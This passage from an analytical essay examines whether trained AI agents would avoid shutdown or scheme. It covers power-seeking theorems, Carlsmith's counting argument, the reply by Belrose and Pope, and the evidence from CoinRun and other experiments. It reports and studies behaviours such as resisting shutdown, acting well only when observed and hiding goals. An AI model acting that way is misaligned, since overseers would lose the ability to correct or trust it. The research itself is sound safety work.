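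Observing an agent can improve the weights on the priors, but only if the priors predict different behaviour. In the earlier row of three states, a dense uniform reward leads to the same policy as a single goal 97% of the time at γ = 0.9. An observer who starts with equal weights and sees such a policy should raise the weight on the single-goal prior only from 50% to 51%.

A mixture also keeps any assumption that all its components share. If every component attaches rewards to the same states, for instance, the mixture can't correct a poor choice of states.

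Norton goes further and concludes from the paradoxes of indifference that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. On Norton's view, someone who knows nothing should give equal support to every claim that logic leaves open. "The agent prefers state 1" would get the same support as "the agent prefers state 1 or state 2", whereas a probability normally increases as we add alternatives. Avoiding shutdown would then get no more support than accepting it, however many states lie beyond the hub. This avoids the arbitrary results above, but it rules out averages such as POWER, which need probabilities.

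### Matching the prior to the purpose

The lack of a universal prior matters less once we know what the prior is for. If it is meant to describe an environment, for example by measuring how many useful options a position offers, a simple symmetric prior can be enough. A researcher can use i.i.d. uniform rewards as a standard test without believing that any agent has them. The list of states needs the most care. Dreamland's many ways of counting sheep should count as one state if the differences don't matter for the comparison, and the researcher should divide every environment into states in the same way.

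Detecting agency requires a prior that favours goals we would accept as explanations of behaviour. A prior based on description length suits this better than one based on independence or sparsity, because it favours goals that are short to describe, such as keeping ten machines running or never lying. The observer should choose the description language before seeing the behaviour, because otherwise they could invent a short word for whatever the system did. In a small grid where the plausible goals are places to reach, counting rewarded states may be an adequate substitute and is much easier to compute.

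To predict what a real system will do, we need evidence about it, such as what its designers rewarded and how it behaved in other situations. Leaving this evidence out to keep the prior neutral would make the prediction worse. The 91% probability of avoiding shutdown in the hub environment describes the environment under a symmetric prior. It is a reasonable forecast for a particular system only if we have reason to think the system's goals resemble draws from that prior.

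## From random rewards to the goals of trained systems

An AI system's goals come from training rather than a random draw. Training rules out many goals, because a system that pursued them would have behaved differently. Many other goals fit the same behaviour, though, so predicting what the system will do next requires deciding how likely each of them is.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the power-seeking theorems to this case. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both reaching the coin and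 reaching the end. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained this way ignored the coin when it was somewhere else and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They then put the agent in a new state from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training, and where one action leads to shutdown. They also assume that all rewards are non-negative and that the agent is patient.

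Let T be the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects only once. Let r be the reward of another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let V be its expected number of visits there, with later visits discounted. The agent shuts down only if T is at least r × V, so if V is above 1, T must be larger than r. If the two rewards are swapped, the other state is worth at least T × V and shutdown is worth only r, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states outside training, so the new reward function is still in the compatible set. If n states allow such a swap, the theorem of Turner and Tadepalli implies that the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that give it a strict preference.

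For a state with a self-loop that is d steps away, V = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, V is above 1 for every such state up to 22 steps away. Ten such states are enough to give a figure of 10/11, or 91%.

Part of this result comes from the assumption that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the hub environment, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting that reward. With a single alternative one step away and independent uniform rewards, the agent avoids shutdown exactly half the time. If the shutdown reward comes only once, an alternative that gives r at every step is worth 10r at γ = 0.9, and the agent avoids shutdown 95% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as the agent becomes more patient, so the permutations hardly matter for very patient agents.

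### Where the symmetry returns

The proof permutes rewards only among states the agent never saw in training. A uniform draw from the compatible set treats those rewards as unrelated to anything the agent learned. So if all rewards are independent, the agent is exactly as likely to avoid shutdown in the new state as if nobody had trained it.

The proof also seems to need an assumption about whether the agent could have reached the unseen states during training. If it could have but stayed away, its behaviour is evidence that their rewards are low. Swapping a high reward into one of them could then make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal and so exclude the new reward function from the compatible set.

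The uniform draw describes CoinRun poorly. When the coin is in an unusual place, every state in the level is new. If the rewards in those states were unrelated to training, the agent should have headed for arbitrary places, but it ran competently to the end of the level. It had learned a simple rule that carried over to new levels, though not the rule its designers wanted.

Even a small chance of learning a general rule can reverse the prediction that an agent will usually avoid shutdown. Suppose each situation offers ten alternatives to shutdown, so an agent with independent rewards accepts shutdown one time in 11. Suppose also that the rule "accept shutdown whenever asked" has a prior probability of 1%. If the agent accepts shutdown in three training situations, the odds in favour of the rule grow by a factor of 11³ = 1,331, and its probability rises to 93%. The agent should then accept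 shutdown in a new situation with probability 94%, compared with 9% under independent rewards.

But "accept shutdown if refusing would be noticed" predicts the same three observations. If this rule also starts with a probability of 1%, the agent has only a 49% chance of accepting shutdown in a new situation where nobody would notice a refusal. More training examples of the same kind don't help distinguish the two rules, because both predict them equally well.

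### The counting argument for scheming

The second rule is a simple case of what *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls *scheming*, which means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a plan makes sense only for a model that knows it is in training and cares about what happens after the current *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model that would get high rewards. One pursues the goal that the training rewards specify, another wants reward for its own sake, and a third pursues a different goal that coincides with the specified one in training.

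Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model of one of these three kinds needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, reward or something that closely tracks gold coins. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or happiness, because almost any long-run goal could give it a reason to collect coins now and wait. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to the other three kinds. According to the *counting argument*, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

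This argument depends on a prior over goals. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so saying that "more" goals lead to scheming requires a measure. He also hesitates to infer "more likely" from "more goals", because training may favour one kind of model as a whole. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat Mexican. The probability of scheming is 25% if each of the four kinds of model is equally likely, but close to 100% if each individual goal is.

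Carlsmith puts more weight on a *hazy* version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to dismiss it. His estimate for goal-directed models capable of scheming is also about 25%, but he reached it by judgement rather than by counting kinds of model.

Even a very lopsided count may not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million. But a step can separate two goals only if they differ in some way that training responds to, and a schemer that behaves identically to an honest model gets the same reward. Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming requires extra reasoning, and that training will disfavour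 it because the model could use that computation to earn more reward.

Whether most goals would motivate scheming also depends on how sparse they are. Carlsmith describes a model that wants to make at least one paperclip but has no chance to do so during the episode. This model gives up nothing by playing along with training, so even a small chance of later success is enough to motivate scheming. A model with many preferences about the present has more to lose. If it gives up 1 unit of value by playing along and would gain 20 from later success, it needs a chance of success above 5%. A prior that favours sparse, long-term goals therefore makes scheming look more common than a prior under which models also care about many things in the meantime.

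Katja Grace pointed out another problem to Carlsmith. Once a model is scheming, its exact goal no longer affects its behaviour in training, so further training may turn a desire for paperclips into a desire for staples. A model that wants paperclips then gains little by scheming. Scheming seems likely because many different goals could motivate it, but training could also move a scheming model from one of those goals to another, which makes scheming less useful for protecting any one of them.

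### Does the argument misuse indifference?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that answer the 992 training problems correctly get nearly every other problem wrong. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise.

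Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do poorly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Normal training avoids such networks, even though their weights were usually close to those it finds.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, whose answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They consider a defence based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that we may apply the principle to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, we could perhaps count goals without counting functions. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is just a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and that there is little reason to expect training to produce such a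 slot. Carlsmith also thinks that a model's goals are likely to be tangled up with its habits and skills, which would make it harder for training to turn the model into a schemer.

The parody is a strong objection to treating every function or goal as equally likely, but it doesn't support Belrose and Pope's own estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low requires evidence that training actively disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some, such as the tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But language models already respond sharply to small changes in ordinary use, such as a single "not" that reverses the meaning of a request.

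Several commenters on the essay replied that we should count settings of a network's weights. Many settings can produce the same behaviour. If one function uses 100 of 1,000 available bits, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce it. A function that uses 600 bits has only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. Counting settings therefore works like a simplicity prior. It favours a general method of addition over a memorised table, so the parody doesn't refute this version of the argument.

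However, this version gives schemers a much smaller advantage. Carlsmith supposes that a large model knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so picking out one takes about 13 bits. If an honest model needs one particular concept as its goal and a schemer can use any of them, schemers start out 10,000 times as likely. But a schemer also needs something like an instruction to pursue its goal later and behave well until then. If this takes 20 extra bits, honest models become about 100 times as likely as schemers. One commenter argues that the extra instruction would be short because a very capable system would already be able to plan and deceive. Nobody has measured how many bits it would take.

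*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, compares the debate to Bertrand's puzzle about random chords. A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the space under almost any measure, unless the measure builds in very specific information. The post's author answered by analogy that hardly any of the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet a selection process can easily favour legs. The commenter's argument is a good reason to distrust a powerful network with random weights, but a much weaker reason to distrust a trained one, because training adds the kind of specific information the commenter has in mind.

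Experiments could test both ways of counting. One could test whether the number of wrong goals matters by training agents on versions of CoinRun in which the coin always appears next to one, three or nine other objects, then testing them with the objects separated. If all compatible goals are equally likely, agents should follow the coin in 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10 of training runs, respectively. If they follow it equally often in all three versions, the number of wrong goals has little effect.

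One could test the claim about weights by drawing random settings of a small network's weights, keeping those that fit the training data, and checking whether they generalise as well as trained networks do.

One result counts against weighting goals equally. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of CoinRun's training episodes was enough to correct the agent's behaviour. The agent learned the intended goal, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the training data.

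### Sparse and dense training signals

If we can't predict a system's goals by counting, we might be able to predict them from how developers train it. *Pre-training* teaches a language model to predict text by correcting its prediction for every token. A reward at the end of a long task, by contrast, reflects only how well the whole attempt went. Xu and Rivera suggest thinking of pre-training as a very dense reward signal. They speculate that a model trained mostly this way could learn to understand human values and follow instructions without becoming goal-directed. Developers who then used reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent would need only a reasonably good reward, because the model would already understand what they wanted.

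This conjecture combines two meanings of "dense". Feedback can be dense in the sense that the learner gets it often, and a goal can be dense in the sense that it covers many states. Chess shows how the two can come apart:

| Training | Feedback | What the system might act as if it pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the moves of players who always try to win | After every move | Winning |
| Learn chess from results alone | After every game | Winning, or many things that usually help, such as keeping pieces |
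| Predict text by millions of authors | After every token | Many different goals, depending on the text |

Belrose and Pope also expect a model that imitates goal-directed behaviour well to act as if it had a similar goal. Potential-based shaping is another counterexample, because it makes feedback denser without changing which policy is best. Even if a system does learn dense rewards and so values many states, it may settle in one of them if it is patient, just like an agent with a single goal.

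A trained system may also pursue something other than its training reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention that rewards change a network's weights but don't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

Xu and Rivera also cite evidence that certain deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would make it hard for them to carry out long chains of reasoning internally. This matters less for models that write out their reasoning, since they run the network again for each token.

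Whether feedback scores outcomes or actions may better explain any difference between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls objectives that score outcomes *consequentialist* and those that score actions directly *deontological*. Imitating people is a deontological objective, however often the learner gets feedback. Any policy can be optimal when rewards attach to actions, so pre-training by itself gives a model little reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Rewarding a system for curing cancer does give it such a reason. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because developers can reward a result like this without knowing how to achieve it.

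Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance that resemble random policies and random rewards. A robot controlled by a network with random weights will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that uses such a network to score its camera images, and tries to maximise the score, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels of performance. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about their preferences to make a consequentialist objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent.

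The argument assumes that the designer's preferences are sparse, meaning that nearly all outcomes are worth about zero to the designer and a few are very good or very bad. It also assumes that the present is far better than a typical outcome. If most outcomes the agent could bring about were as good as the present, even a random objective would usually do little harm.

If only one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰ were acceptable, picking it out would take about 100 bits of information, less than a page of text contains. Acceptable outcomes would have to be far rarer than that to make a safe objective unattainable, and how rare they are depends partly on how finely we divide outcomes.

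### Evidence from trained models

Small trained agents tend to pursue things that went together with reward in training. Besides CoinRun, Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were many, then destroyed the forest in a new environment. A prior centred on features linked to reward in training predicts this pattern, while an i.i.d. prior over unseen states does not.

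Thorstad expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer and less extreme. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The refusal is evidence that the model could recognise what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act if it had the power, and a model hiding its true goals would have given the same answer.

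In the 2026 grid experiments, GPT-OSS-20B's actions fit a strong preference for the assigned goal and a weak one for keys better than they fit independent random rewards on every square, which would rarely have led the model toward the goal. A preference for the goal alone also fits less well, because the model should then not have preferred the route with the useless key. Preferences for the goal and for keys are sparse in features but not tied to particular squares, since a key can be anywhere.

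In the 2025 block-tower experiments, most models performed worse than they were able to. This is evidence against treating those models as optimal for any single reward function, sparse or dense, though newer models may be more consistent.

In both sets of experiments, researchers gave the model its goal, so the results provide little evidence about what it would pursue without instructions. They also provide almost no evidence about scheming, because a schemer would have had strong reason to complete these tasks normally. A more informative test would give a model repeated chances to gain something its developers don't want it to have, and vary only whether it has reason to believe that someone is watching.
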